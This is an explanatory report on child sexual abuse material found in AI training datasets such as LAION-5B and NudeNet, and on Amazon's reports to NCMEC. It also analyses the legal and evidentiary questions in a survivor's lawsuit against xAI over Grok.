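Confirmed matches led to others, because software could search LAION-5B for pictures with similar content. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one portion of the dataset. The initial check found 27 matches. A search for similar pictures produced 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, but these included only 43 different images, since some appeared up to eight times.

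Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for images not on any hash list, and sent its highest-scoring results to the Canadian Centre.

He also compared exact hashes from NCMEC with hashes of the pictures in LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it had computed hashes in early 2023 for a different reason, to stop anyone from tampering with the dataset by replacing the picture at a link.

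### How much he found

404 Media reported that Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. LAION also gives the figure of 1,008. The other 2,218 may also include CSAM. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible", and the Centre presumably couldn't view pictures that had gone offline.

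LAION counts the 1,008 as links, which would probably mean there were fewer than 1,008 different images. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) instead counts them as images, some of which the dataset included more than once, so there would have been more than 1,008 entries.

About one in 5.8 million entries in LAION-5B was validated as abuse material, and about one in 1.8 million was suspected to be.

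The validated rate is a lower bound, partly because Thiel could check only a small part of the dataset. The Register reports that he examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset. The rate among those was much higher, roughly 30 validated entries per million, but he had chosen many of them because they looked suspicious, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to all of LAION-5B.

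As quoted by IT World Canada, Thiel's report calls the result a "significant undercount" because hash lists are incomplete and many pictures had disappeared from the web. Thiel also had no access to the images LAION originally downloaded, and the classifiers that rate pictures as unsafe make mistakes.

About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. If the missing pictures contained CSAM at the same rate as the rest, the full count would be about 1,440 instead of 1,008. That estimate may be too low, because child-protection bodies work to remove abuse images, which therefore probably disappear faster than other pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the true total could be two to five times what he had found. Even five times the validated count would be less than one in a million entries.

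### LAION's response

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. In its first statement, LAION said that its datasets contained only links and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press the day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months.

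Over the following months, LAION collected hashes from the Canadian Centre, the IWF and Thiel. It compared them with the hashes it had already computed, so its staff never had to open a suspect link.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre | About 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | About 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| LAION's combined total | | 2,236 |

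The three results add up to 2,861, not 2,236. LAION doesn't explain the difference, but some entries probably matched hashes from more than one source.

The results depended heavily on whose list LAION used. If LAION had used only the IWF's list, it would have found 18 matches among nearly six billion entries and might have concluded that there was hardly a problem.

On 30 August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the 2,236 links, which made up 0.38 per million of the original entries. LAION calls the number a "strict upper bound" on links to CSAM known to its partners, and says this figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links.

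LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then. But because LAION used exact hashes, the figure is an upper limit only on working links to exact copies of files on those lists. It doesn't contradict Thiel's view that the dataset contained more CSAM than he had found.

Releasing a cleaned dataset also created a risk, because anyone could compare it with the old one to see which links were missing. Thiel had warned that a list of those links would lead people straight to the abuse images. To hide them, LAION removed many other entries at the same time. It removed about 65 million entries from one version of Re-LAION-5B and 176 million from a stricter version that excludes most pornography.

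### Applying the rate to other datasets

Nothing in Thiel's study supports using these rates to estimate how much CSAM another company's dataset contains. Stanford scanned only the LAION dataset, as Fortune (2023) noted. For example, xAI trained Grok 4.5 on more than a billion images, but the study gives no basis for applying Thiel's validated rate of about 170 abuse images per billion to them.

xAI collected its images differently, and its mix of crawled pages and posts from X might contain more CSAM than Common Crawl or less. Filtering could make an even bigger difference. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. If xAI did that, its training data might contain almost no known CSAM, however much its crawler picked up.

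Thiel suspected that other image models had the same problem to varying degrees. His experience makes his suspicion worth considering, but he couldn't check the data of companies that keep it private.

Even a reliable rate for CSAM in general would reveal little about whether Doe's images were in LAION-5B. The Canadian Centre's list produced about one match for every 12,400 hashes, so a typical image on it was very unlikely to be in the dataset as an exact copy. Doe's images are atypical because they have circulated widely for two decades. LAION's account gives totals without identifying victims, so it doesn't show whether any of the matches came from her series.

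### From the dataset to the models

Thiel showed that LAION-5B contained links to CSAM. The Stanford Internet Observatory went further in its summary, writing that models such as Stable Diffusion "are trained directly on CSAM". That is an inference, though a strong one for the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

The inference holds only if Stable Diffusion's developers used a part of LAION-5B that contained the links, downloaded the pictures while they were still online, and did not filter them out. By LAION's count, 788 of the 1,714 entries that matched Thiel's hashes were in the English part, which the developers used. They also probably downloaded the pictures while they were online, since a link that still worked in late 2023 had probably worked a year or more earlier, when they were training the model.

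It is less certain how Stable Diffusion's training data was filtered. Thiel told Hendrix that the first versions were trained on a broad selection of LAION-5B that included pictures rated unsafe. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on "a filtered subset" and then adjusted them to reduce unwanted behaviour. It also pointed out that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5, the one that most concerned Thiel. The Register noted that Stability AI did not say whether its subset contained CSAM. "Filtered" may not refer to safety, because one of the selections used for Stable Diffusion was filtered for visually attractive pictures.

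The finding has less bearing on some other models, such as Google's image generator Imagen. Thiel's report mentions that Google trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M. Google told 404 Media that it used that dataset only for the first research version, which it never released, and that it had never used LAION-5B for Imagen.

Thiel did not measure how the abuse images affected what any model produced. In his report, as quoted by 404 Media, he acknowledges that a model can generate CSAM by combining concepts, and says only that the presence of the real abuse images "likely does still exert influence". To measure that influence, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the abuse images and one without, and knowingly training on CSAM would be a crime.

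Thiel was also concerned that repeated copies could reinforce the images of particular victims. Up to eight copies of an image were reported in one part of LAION-5B. That is far fewer than the 100 or more near-duplicates that the training data contained for most of the images researchers later extracted from Stable Diffusion. Other parts of LAION-5B may have held more copies. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that LAION-5B contained 700 million duplicate images of all kinds.

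### Old copies and existing models

LAION could take down its own copies of the dataset, but not those that other people had already downloaded. It urged them to delete the data or remove any suspected CSAM, and has since suggested that they compare their copies with Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version, and delete anything that isn't in it. Nobody can readily check how many have done so, because no central authority controls an open dataset. At least some researchers have switched to Re-LAION-5B. The 2025 paper on captions used it to build a dataset of 19 million images.

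Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it, so Thiel also recommended that websites stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly if it lacked safeguards (Fortune, 2023). Nine days after publishing the study, he told Hendrix he knew of no site that had removed such a model. He estimated that people had built thousands of other models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them to produce explicit pictures.

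When LAION released the cleaned dataset in August 2024, Thiel praised its improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page at about the same time, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could still use and share it. In July 2026, Lieff Cabraser added Stability AI to the Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit over downloadable models allegedly trained on CSAM.

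### Is there a link to Grok?

Ars Technica found no indication that xAI used LAION-5B, but xAI has not named the public datasets it trained on.

LAION had withdrawn the original dataset about a year before xAI released Aurora. xAI would have needed an older copy, or a dataset that someone else had derived from one, to train on images from the links that Thiel found. If it had used Re-LAION-5B, it would have avoided the links that LAION removed.

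Before Aurora, Grok used FLUX.1, a model made by the German company Black Forest Labs. The company's founders included several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, who had used LAION data for that work. Their involvement doesn't show what they trained FLUX.1 on. Even proof that FLUX.1 was trained on LAION-5B would not establish Doe's claim about xAI's own models.

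## What has been found in other training data since?

Since Thiel's study, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection has found known abuse images in NudeNet, a public dataset for building nudity detectors, and Amazon has found thousands of abuse files in web data it gathered to train its own models. Neither discovery involved xAI or showed that an image generator had learned from the files. NudeNet is the closer precedent for Doe's claim because some of its images showed survivors the authorities had already identified.

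### NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography sites. Developers used it to train a classifier that detects nudity, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. A site where academics share research data had offered the collection for download since June 2019.

404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended the accounts of an app developer, Mark Russo, after he uploaded a training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Russo reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal. The article describes the dataset as widely used, cited in academic papers and distributed through an academic file-sharing site, a description that fits NudeNet. Google had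 evidently flagged at least one of the files, so existing tools could detect the problem. By then the dataset had been public for about six years.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection searched the collection with image-matching software and manual review, and announced the results in October 2025. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* gives a total of nearly 680 images. That total includes images the Centre only suspected were CSAM, and other "harmful and abusive" material involving minors. The Centre looked only for material it already knew about, so it would have missed any new abuse images.

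More than 120 of the images showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors. Unpublished reported this as more than 120 victims, but the Centre counted images, and several could show the same person.

About one NudeNet image in 1,000 was on the Centre's list of concerns, whereas about one in 5.8 million entries in LAION-5B was validated CSAM. The two counts cover different categories of material, and Thiel could check only a small part of LAION-5B, but these differences can't explain most of the gap. It more likely arose because NudeNet's images came partly from pornography sites, while LAION included images of all kinds.

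This matters for Grok because xAI probably trained its image generator on adult sexual images. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company gathered a special collection of them, but if it did, NudeNet would be a better guide to the risk than LAION-5B.

The Centre found more than 250 academic works that had cited the NudeNet dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Unlike LAION-5B, which linked to pictures, NudeNet contained the pictures themselves, so anyone who downloaded the whole collection received the abuse images too.

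The Centre sent a removal notice to the site hosting the dataset, and the site no longer offered the images by the time of the announcement. As with LAION-5B, the takedown didn't remove copies that researchers had already made. Lloyd Richardson, the Centre's director of technology, called the presence of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable".

### How close NudeNet comes to Doe's claim

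Doe alleges that images of an identified survivor were in a dataset used to build an AI system, and the Centre showed that this had happened with NudeNet. LAION's published totals don't show how many of the matching images were of identified victims. According to Doe's lawyers, the Centre also linked AI-generated pictures on X to her series, so it has the hashes and trained analysts to search xAI's data in a similar way if given access.

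The Centre could search NudeNet because the dataset was public. It did not name any of the survivors, so nothing connects Doe to the dataset. There is also no evidence linking NudeNet to Grok.

A nudity detector only reports whether a picture contains nudity, so it can't generate new images of a survivor, which is the harm that Doe's lawyers say training makes worse. The Centre also did not show that the detector's developers had trained on the particular files it found, although they probably used at least some of them, since the collection existed for that purpose.

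### Amazon's million reports

During 2025, Amazon compared images and videos in its private training data, which came from the public web, with a database of hashes of known abuse material. It removed the matches and reported them to NCMEC. The scale became public on 29 January 2026, when Bloomberg reported that there were hundreds of thousands of files. Malaysia's The Star reprinted the article as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

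Most of the files Amazon's scanner flagged were not CSAM. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set "an over-inclusive threshold", accepting many false matches to miss fewer real ones. It later disclosed in its transparency report for 2025 that the scanner had flagged 1,098,047 files, of which human reviewers confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports.

Amazon's scanner produced about 250 false matches for every real one, so the chance that a flagged picture was CSAM, on that evidence alone, was 0.4 percent. The same caution would apply to any unchecked perceptual match from xAI's data.

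Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items but does not give the total. If it scanned at least two billion, the confirmed rate was at most about two per million. That is compatible with the 0.38 per million that LAION removed from its dataset, but the two rates can't be properly compared without Amazon's total.

NCMEC mainly complained that it couldn't do anything with the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting system, the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave "very little to almost no information" about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. The law doesn't require companies to provide those details, but without them NCMEC couldn't get the files removed and the police couldn't look for offenders. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, that the reports didn't even include the files or their hashes. Pfefferkorn adds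 in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC had learned about the false matches only a week earlier.

Amazon's position on what it could trace changed within a few months. In January it told Bloomberg that because of how it sourced the data, "we don't have the data that comprises an actionable report". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an Amazon representative had also told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content. But on 22 April Amazon wrote to Senator Grassley that it had identified web addresses for the confirmed files "where available" and passed them to NCMEC, so it could evidently trace at least some of the material.

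People at Amazon now check matches from the public web before the company reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, which summarises a letter that NCMEC sent in August 2026. Amazon's reports also include source addresses and file names.

Nobody has shown that an Amazon model trained on any of the 4,376 files. Amazon says that before training it removed everything the scanner flagged, and that it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM. Outsiders haven't examined the training data.

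If one of those files had shown a particular survivor, she could truthfully have said that her image was in data Amazon had collected for training, even if no Amazon model was ever trained on it.

### How the reports were misread

For six months many people believed that Amazon's reports were about AI-generated images. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn explains that companies tick it for different reasons. Some have found AI-generated CSAM, some have caught a user uploading an old abuse image to an AI tool, and Amazon had found matches in training data.

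In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon made 380,000 of those reports, none of which concerned AI-generated material.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025, not including Amazon's, about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that reports of such material were in fact "very low-volume" now looks too optimistic. The IWF says AI-generated abuse images have grown exponentially in volume and severity since October 2023, though they are still a comparatively small share of the abuse material its analysts deal with.

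NCMEC's total of 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025 still includes 1.1 million from Amazon. Amazon has withdrawn nearly all of those, so most of the 1.5 million were false alarms, and the total is a poor measure of either AI-generated CSAM or CSAM in training data.

### What other developers have found

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists Amazon's reports separately from the roughly 12,000 reports in which companies said they had found CSAM in training data. Other companies, or at least other reporting accounts, must therefore have made those 12,000. This is hard to reconcile with McNulty's remark to Bloomberg that Amazon's peers had together made only "a handful of reports". She may have meant that the number was small compared with Amazon's million, or NCMEC may have categorized the reports differently later.

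The 12,000 figure also comes from companies' reports to NCMEC, which no one outside the companies verified. Amazon's experience shows how misleading an unchecked count can be, although McNulty said the other companies' reports contained enough detail for NCMEC to give the police useful information.

Bloomberg asked several developers whether they search their training data. The Star gives their answers:

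| Developer | Searches training data for CSAM | What it says it found |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Suspected CSAM, reported to NCMEC |
| Google | Yes | Potential CSAM, reported to NCMEC |
| OpenAI | Yes | Potential CSAM, reported to NCMEC |
| Meta | Yes | No comment on whether it has found any |
| Anthropic | Yes | Has not reported any from its training data |

The article includes no answer from xAI, whose own description of its filters is vaguer.

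David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that anyone who will "hoover up a ton of the Internet" is going to get CSAM. Thorn supplies detection tools, so it has a commercial interest in developers believing this, but the results from LAION-5B and Amazon support it. xAI's crawler therefore quite likely picked up some CSAM, though not necessarily any images of Doe. That makes her allegation more plausible than it would have been before 2023. Thiel told Bloomberg that there are "always some errors" in filtering, so searching the data before training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

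Developers can get help with such searches. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared its list of 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had asked for it. NCMEC's analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash to the list. Rust-Smith said that many more companies, including some of the largest, had asked Thorn for help cleaning datasets over the previous year.

### Ordinary photographs of children

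Researchers have also found lawful photographs of children in training data. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION-5B contained links to 170 photographs of identifiable Brazilian children, taken in settings such as birthday parties and schools. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported links to 190 photographs of Australian children. Captions or web addresses often revealed a child's name, and sometimes where and when the picture was taken.

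By September 2024, Human Rights Watch had found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION confirmed that the pictures reported to it were in the dataset. *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirms that LAION removed them from the new version.

Human Rights Watch says it reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, which is fewer than 5,850 images. The 720 children would therefore mean at least one child for roughly every eight images reviewed. A random sample would be unlikely to contain so many identifiable children from just two countries, which suggests that the researchers were searching for them. The finding shows that such pictures were in the dataset but can't be used to estimate how many there were.

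These photographs are not evidence of CSAM. Human Rights Watch could look at them lawfully, without hash lists or help from a child-protection body, and it identified the children from captions instead of police records. It describes a loss of privacy and a risk that models trained on such pictures will help people make convincing fakes of children.

The finding has some bearing on how Grok might have learned Doe's face. Many of the photographs had been seen by few people and did not turn up in ordinary web searches. One came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted". A web scrape can therefore include ordinary pictures of private individuals, and if Grok drew Doe without an upload, it might conceivably have learned her appearance from one. This is still unlikely, because she was a small child more than two decades ago, when families put far fewer photographs online.

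In a claim closer to Doe's, Human Rights Watch says that people have used models trained on LAION-5B to generate explicit images of survivors whose abuse images were in the dataset. Even if this is true, the models may have learned the survivors' faces from abuse images that offenders added in later training, not from LAION-5B.

LAION disputed that models trained on its data could reproduce personal information verbatim, while Human Rights Watch called such models "notorious" for leaking it. Both overstated their case, since research had already found that Stable Diffusion copied training images, but only rarely.

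### A newer dataset

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion images and captions released in 2023. CommonPool's creators drew on the same web archive as LAION and acknowledge that the two datasets overlap substantially. The researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries in April 2025 and searched it for personal information. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. Among the rest, the researchers found children's names, faces, birth certificates, passports and health details.

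The dataset's creators had tried to protect people by using software to detect faces, which the download tool would then blur. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million images of real faces, and anyone downloading the images can turn the blurring off. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times, but the researchers couldn't tell whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

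Hong and colleagues were not looking for CSAM, so their audit doesn't show how much CommonPool contains. CommonPool's creators discarded pictures that software rated as sexual, which LAION had kept, and this probably removed some abuse images. But CommonPool overlaps with LAION-5B, so it could also contain some of the links Thiel found. The published list includes a hash for each image, so a child-protection body with hashes of the same type could check for matches.

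## What would Doe have to prove in court, and how could she get the evidence?

To win on the training allegation, Doe would have to prove that xAI held images of her abuse and knew they were CSAM. Her claims about the pictures Grok generated don't depend on training. If those claims survive xAI's early objections, her lawyers could demand the company records that would confirm or refute the training allegation.

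### The statutes

Doe's main claims rest on federal criminal law. Hetzscholdt lists three provisions, all in Title 18 of the United States Code. Section 2252A makes it a crime to receive, distribute or possess CSAM, among other things. Section 2255 lets victims sue over such crimes, and section 2252A(f) provides another basis for suing. Doe can sue even if no prosecutor has brought charges, and she has to show only that a violation more likely than not took place.

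Section 2255 covers anyone who "while a minor, was a victim" of one of the listed crimes and suffered personal injury as a result. She can recover her legal costs plus either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, known as liquidated damages, and the court can add punitive damages. If she chooses the fixed sum, she doesn't have to prove the dollar value of her injury, but she still has to show that she was injured.

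The section is often called Masha's Law, after a young survivor. Congress passed that law in 2006 as part of the Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act, not in 2018, the date CyberScoop gives. The minimum award was $50,000 in April 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Remedy For Personal Injuries* (2000), and had risen to $150,000 by the 2010 edition of the U.S. Code. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 2255* lists a 2018 amendment that replaced the minimum with the current fixed alternative to actual damages, and a 2022 amendment that abolished the deadline for suing.

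If a class won the fixed sum, xAI would owe $150 million for every thousand members. It is less clear whether one victim can collect the sum more than once. In their March complaint, the Tennessee teenagers describe it as "per victim" in one paragraph and request it "per violation" two paragraphs later. A woman who joined that suit in July alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 images of her with Grok. Counting each image as a violation would bring her damages to $1.05 billion.

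The words "while a minor" could be a problem for Doe. She was an adult before xAI released its first image model, so xAI could argue that she was not a minor at the time of any violation by the company. Her lawyers could answer that the images show her as a child, and that each new possessor victimises that child again.

Section 2252A(f) avoids the problem because it is open to "any person aggrieved" by the crimes in that section, whatever her age. It allows injunctions, compensatory and punitive damages, and legal fees. But it sets no fixed amount of damages, so Doe would have to prove the extent of her losses.

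### The knowledge requirement

Section 2252A does not mention training an AI model, so the allegation that xAI trained on Doe's images is legally an allegation that it received, copied or possessed them. Doe wouldn't strictly have to prove that Grok learned anything from them.

Doe would have to prove that xAI acted knowingly, because every offence in section 2252A(a) requires it. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), which concerned a closely related statute, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must know that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. The defendant doesn't have to know who the child is, so Doe wouldn't have to prove that anyone at xAI knew who she was.

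The knowledge requirement is a serious obstacle when a company has scraped a billion pictures and looked at hardly any of them, because even gross carelessness does not meet it. If xAI's crawler picked up one of Doe's images and nobody noticed, xAI would have had the image without committing the crime of knowingly possessing it.

Even if xAI downloaded an image of Doe's abuse unknowingly, it could later learn what the file was. If a hash scan flagged the file and a reviewer confirmed the match, xAI would know it had CSAM, and leaving the file in a training set would be much harder to defend than having downloaded it. The statute offers a narrow defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

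Courts can treat a defendant as knowing something if it believed the thing was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. This doctrine, called wilful blindness, discourages companies from skipping scans to avoid liability. Since Thiel's study of LAION-5B in December 2023, any developer that scrapes the web has had reason to expect some CSAM in its data. An internal message in which xAI managers acknowledged that risk and decided against a hash scan would be powerful evidence for Doe.

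xAI could reply that suspecting there is CSAM somewhere in a billion images is different from knowing about a particular file. If it did scan its data, as several other large developers say they do, the wilful blindness argument would probably fail.

Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Some of xAI's data workers have said they came across AI-generated CSAM, which might establish that the company knew about those files, but wouldn't establish that anyone recognised Doe's old images as CSAM. The statute would require Doe to prove that xAI trained on her images knowingly. Her lawyers' press release accuses the company of "knowingly" doing so, but no published evidence supports the claim that it knew.

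Doe would also have to connect her injury to xAI's actions. xAI could argue that a file in a private dataset, which no person ever opened, did not add to the harm from two decades of circulation. That argument would be weaker if training on the file had led Grok to reproduce her likeness.

### Claims based on generated pictures alone

The federal definition of child pornography includes a picture created or altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. An adult can count as an identifiable minor if she is recognisable and an image of her as a child was used to make the picture.

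If a user uploaded an old image of Doe and Grok altered it, the altered image could meet this definition regardless of what was in Grok's training data. The training data would matter only if nobody had supplied an image. Doe's lawyers would then have to argue that xAI "used" her childhood images by training on them, and courts have little experience with that argument.

The first three claims in the March complaint are built this way. They rely on section 2255 and concern pictures that Grok made from lawful photographs. The table shows how the same offences could apply to Doe's case.

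| Offence in section 2252A | Pictures Grok made of Doe | Her old images in a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(7): producing an altered picture of an identifiable minor, with intent to distribute it | xAI knowingly made such a picture | Does not apply |
| (a)(2): receiving or distributing CSAM | xAI knowingly sent the picture to a user or posted it on X | xAI knowingly received the images from a scrape or a supplier |
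| (a)(5)(B): possessing CSAM | xAI knowingly stored the picture on its servers | xAI knowingly kept the images |

In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio upheld an award of $150,000 under section 2255 to each of two children whose pictures had been altered. Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer, had turned stock photographs of them into pornographic images to use as exhibits in criminal trials. California's federal courts don't have to follow that decision, and it concerned a defendant who knew exactly what he was making.

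xAI could say that its software generates millions of pictures and that nobody at the company saw the ones of Doe. Her lawyers could point to xAI's own admission that it learned of non-consensual sexual images on 28 December 2025, after which Grok's account posted millions more pictures. Whether that kind of general knowledge is enough is likely to be one of the main disputes in the case.

A report to NCMEC would be better evidence, because if xAI had reported a picture of Doe, it would have trouble denying that it knew about the picture. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), xAI did report the Wyoming stepfather's activity in February, which suggests that its systems had flagged at least one of his requests as abusive.

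Another likely defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for publishing what other people provide. It would be most useful against a claim that users had posted Doe's old images on X. It is less suited to a claim about a picture that xAI's own model generated, which may be why the complaint, in Hetzscholdt's summary, portrays xAI as a producer of CSAM and not just the provider of a tool.

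The March complaint also includes state-law claims for negligence and defective design, which don't require proof that xAI knew about any particular image. A failure to check training data could support such a claim, but Doe would still have to show that the failure caused her injury.

### Getting past a motion to dismiss

A defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Rule 8 of the federal civil rules requires only "a short and plain statement", but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a complaint must allege facts that make the claim plausible, not just repeat the words of the statute.

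Doe doesn't need direct evidence at this stage. Lawyers can plead a fact "on information and belief", meaning that they have grounds to believe it but don't know it first-hand. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in San Jose, accepted this in *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017) for facts held mainly by the defendant, which would clearly include the contents of xAI's training data.

Doe's lawyers still have to give the judge some reason to believe the allegation. They could cite the pictures of Doe on X, how long her images have circulated, xAI's use of web scrapes and public posts, and the CSAM that others have found in similar data. None of these proves that xAI had her images, but together they might make it plausible. The claim would be much less likely to be dismissed if the lawyers could name a dataset that contained the images, or a person who had seen them in one.

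In June 2026, a California federal judge let a studio proceed with a copyright claim that Meta had downloaded its films to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*. The judge found the studio's allegations sufficient to infer a "coordinated effort" to gather data. The ruling may be of limited help to Doe, because a plaintiff can prove copyright infringement without proving that the defendant knew it was infringing.

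xAI itself lost the other case, a trade-secret suit against OpenAI. As reported in Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), the judge dismissed it for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI "knowingly obtained or used" confidential information. Doe faces a similar problem. She may persuade a judge that her images were plausibly in the data and still fail to allege enough about what xAI knew.

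Even then, the training allegation might survive alongside the others. Judges usually rule on whole claims, and a claim that xAI possessed CSAM of Doe could go forward based on the generated pictures. Her lawyers could then seek evidence relevant to any part of that claim. xAI could ask the judge to exclude training from it, and the judge might agree if the supporting facts were too weak.

### What xAI might have to hand over

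During discovery, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. It normally begins after the lawyers have met to plan it. The rules limit it to information that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case.

Doe's lawyers would probably ask first for dataset manifests, which are developers' lists of the files in a training set. A manifest may give each file's hash, the address it came from and the date it was collected. The lawyers could use it to answer several questions that the published accounts leave open.

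Doe would also want the results of any hash scans xAI ran. A confirmed match to her series would show that xAI had her image and when it found out. Filtering logs could then show whether the company removed the file before training. If xAI never ran a scan, its internal messages might explain why.

Contracts with data suppliers might show whether xAI asked for a CSAM check, and any agreement governing the supply of X posts might show how quickly xAI copied them. Separately, records of users' requests would help establish whether someone uploaded a picture of Doe. xAI evidently keeps some of these records, since its reports to NCMEC depend on them.

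Doe's lawyers can also question witnesses under oath. Rule 30(b)(6) lets them require a company to provide a witness to speak for it on listed subjects, such as how it filtered images for Grok Imagine. They can subpoena NCMEC. The court can't compel the Canadian Centre to provide evidence, so the lawyers would need a Canadian court's help unless the Centre cooperated voluntarily.

xAI would probably object that its choice of data is a trade secret, as it did when it challenged California's disclosure law. In litigation that usually leads to restrictions on who may see the records, not to a refusal to produce them. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let authors who were suing it inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access.

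The burden of a search also seems manageable. If one processor core can hash 50 images a second, a thousand cores could search a dataset of a billion images in about five and a half hours. Finding and decoding old copies of the data could take much longer, especially if xAI no longer has the exact set it used for Aurora.

### Handling the images

Doe's lawyers can't simply ask xAI to send them the matching files, because possessing CSAM is a crime for lawyers and their experts too. Boland had to pay damages even though he used his pictures as trial exhibits.

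In criminal cases, section 3509(m) of Title 18 requires child sexual abuse material to stay in the custody of the government or the court. The defence can examine it at a government facility but can't have a copy. Since 2018, victims have had a similar right of access through their lawyers and experts. The section doesn't mention civil cases, so the judge in Doe's case would have to set comparable terms in a protective order.

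The judge could have a neutral expert run the comparison on xAI's computers, using hashes of Doe's series. The lawyers would receive a list of matches with dates and sources but no images. An agency with legal authority to view CSAM could check the matched files. xAI would be expected to report any confirmed CSAM to NCMEC, so the search could also start a police investigation.

Companies must preserve the material in such reports for a year. That period would soon end for reports xAI made in January 2026, but a company facing a lawsuit must also keep relevant evidence. If xAI deleted a dataset before it had reason to expect a suit, Doe might never be able to prove what the dataset contained.

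### The claim against Stability AI

The Tennessee teenagers' lawyers have an advantage over Doe's because they can point to a published audit. Lieff Cabraser alleges that Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on "a dataset known to contain CSAM". CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* connects the allegation to Thiel's 2023 Stanford study of LAION-5B.

The audit is good evidence of what the dataset contained, but it came out about 16 months after the first public release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, so it can't by itself show that Stability AI knew about the CSAM during training. The plaintiffs would need to rely on earlier warnings, or on what the company did with its models after December 2023.

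Unlike Doe, they also allege that the company released models capable of making CSAM, which other companies then built into "nudify" apps. They don't allege that their own photographs were in LAION-5B, so they don't have to match any image to a plaintiff. They do have to show that the training data contributed to the harm, and Stability AI could answer that a model can generate CSAM without having trained on any.

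The plaintiffs may do better with their allegation that Stability AI relaxed its restrictions to win back users. The company had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users complained. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public cites a research paper that found a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2. If the plaintiffs can prove that the company knew of a safer design and dropped it for commercial reasons, their defective-design claim would be much stronger. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

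The amendment also shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify which model made an image. In March the three teenagers attributed their images to xAI's technology, but by July they alleged that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's tools.

### xAI's side

xAI did not respond to reporters about Doe's suit when she filed it, and the company's public statements on related matters don't address training.

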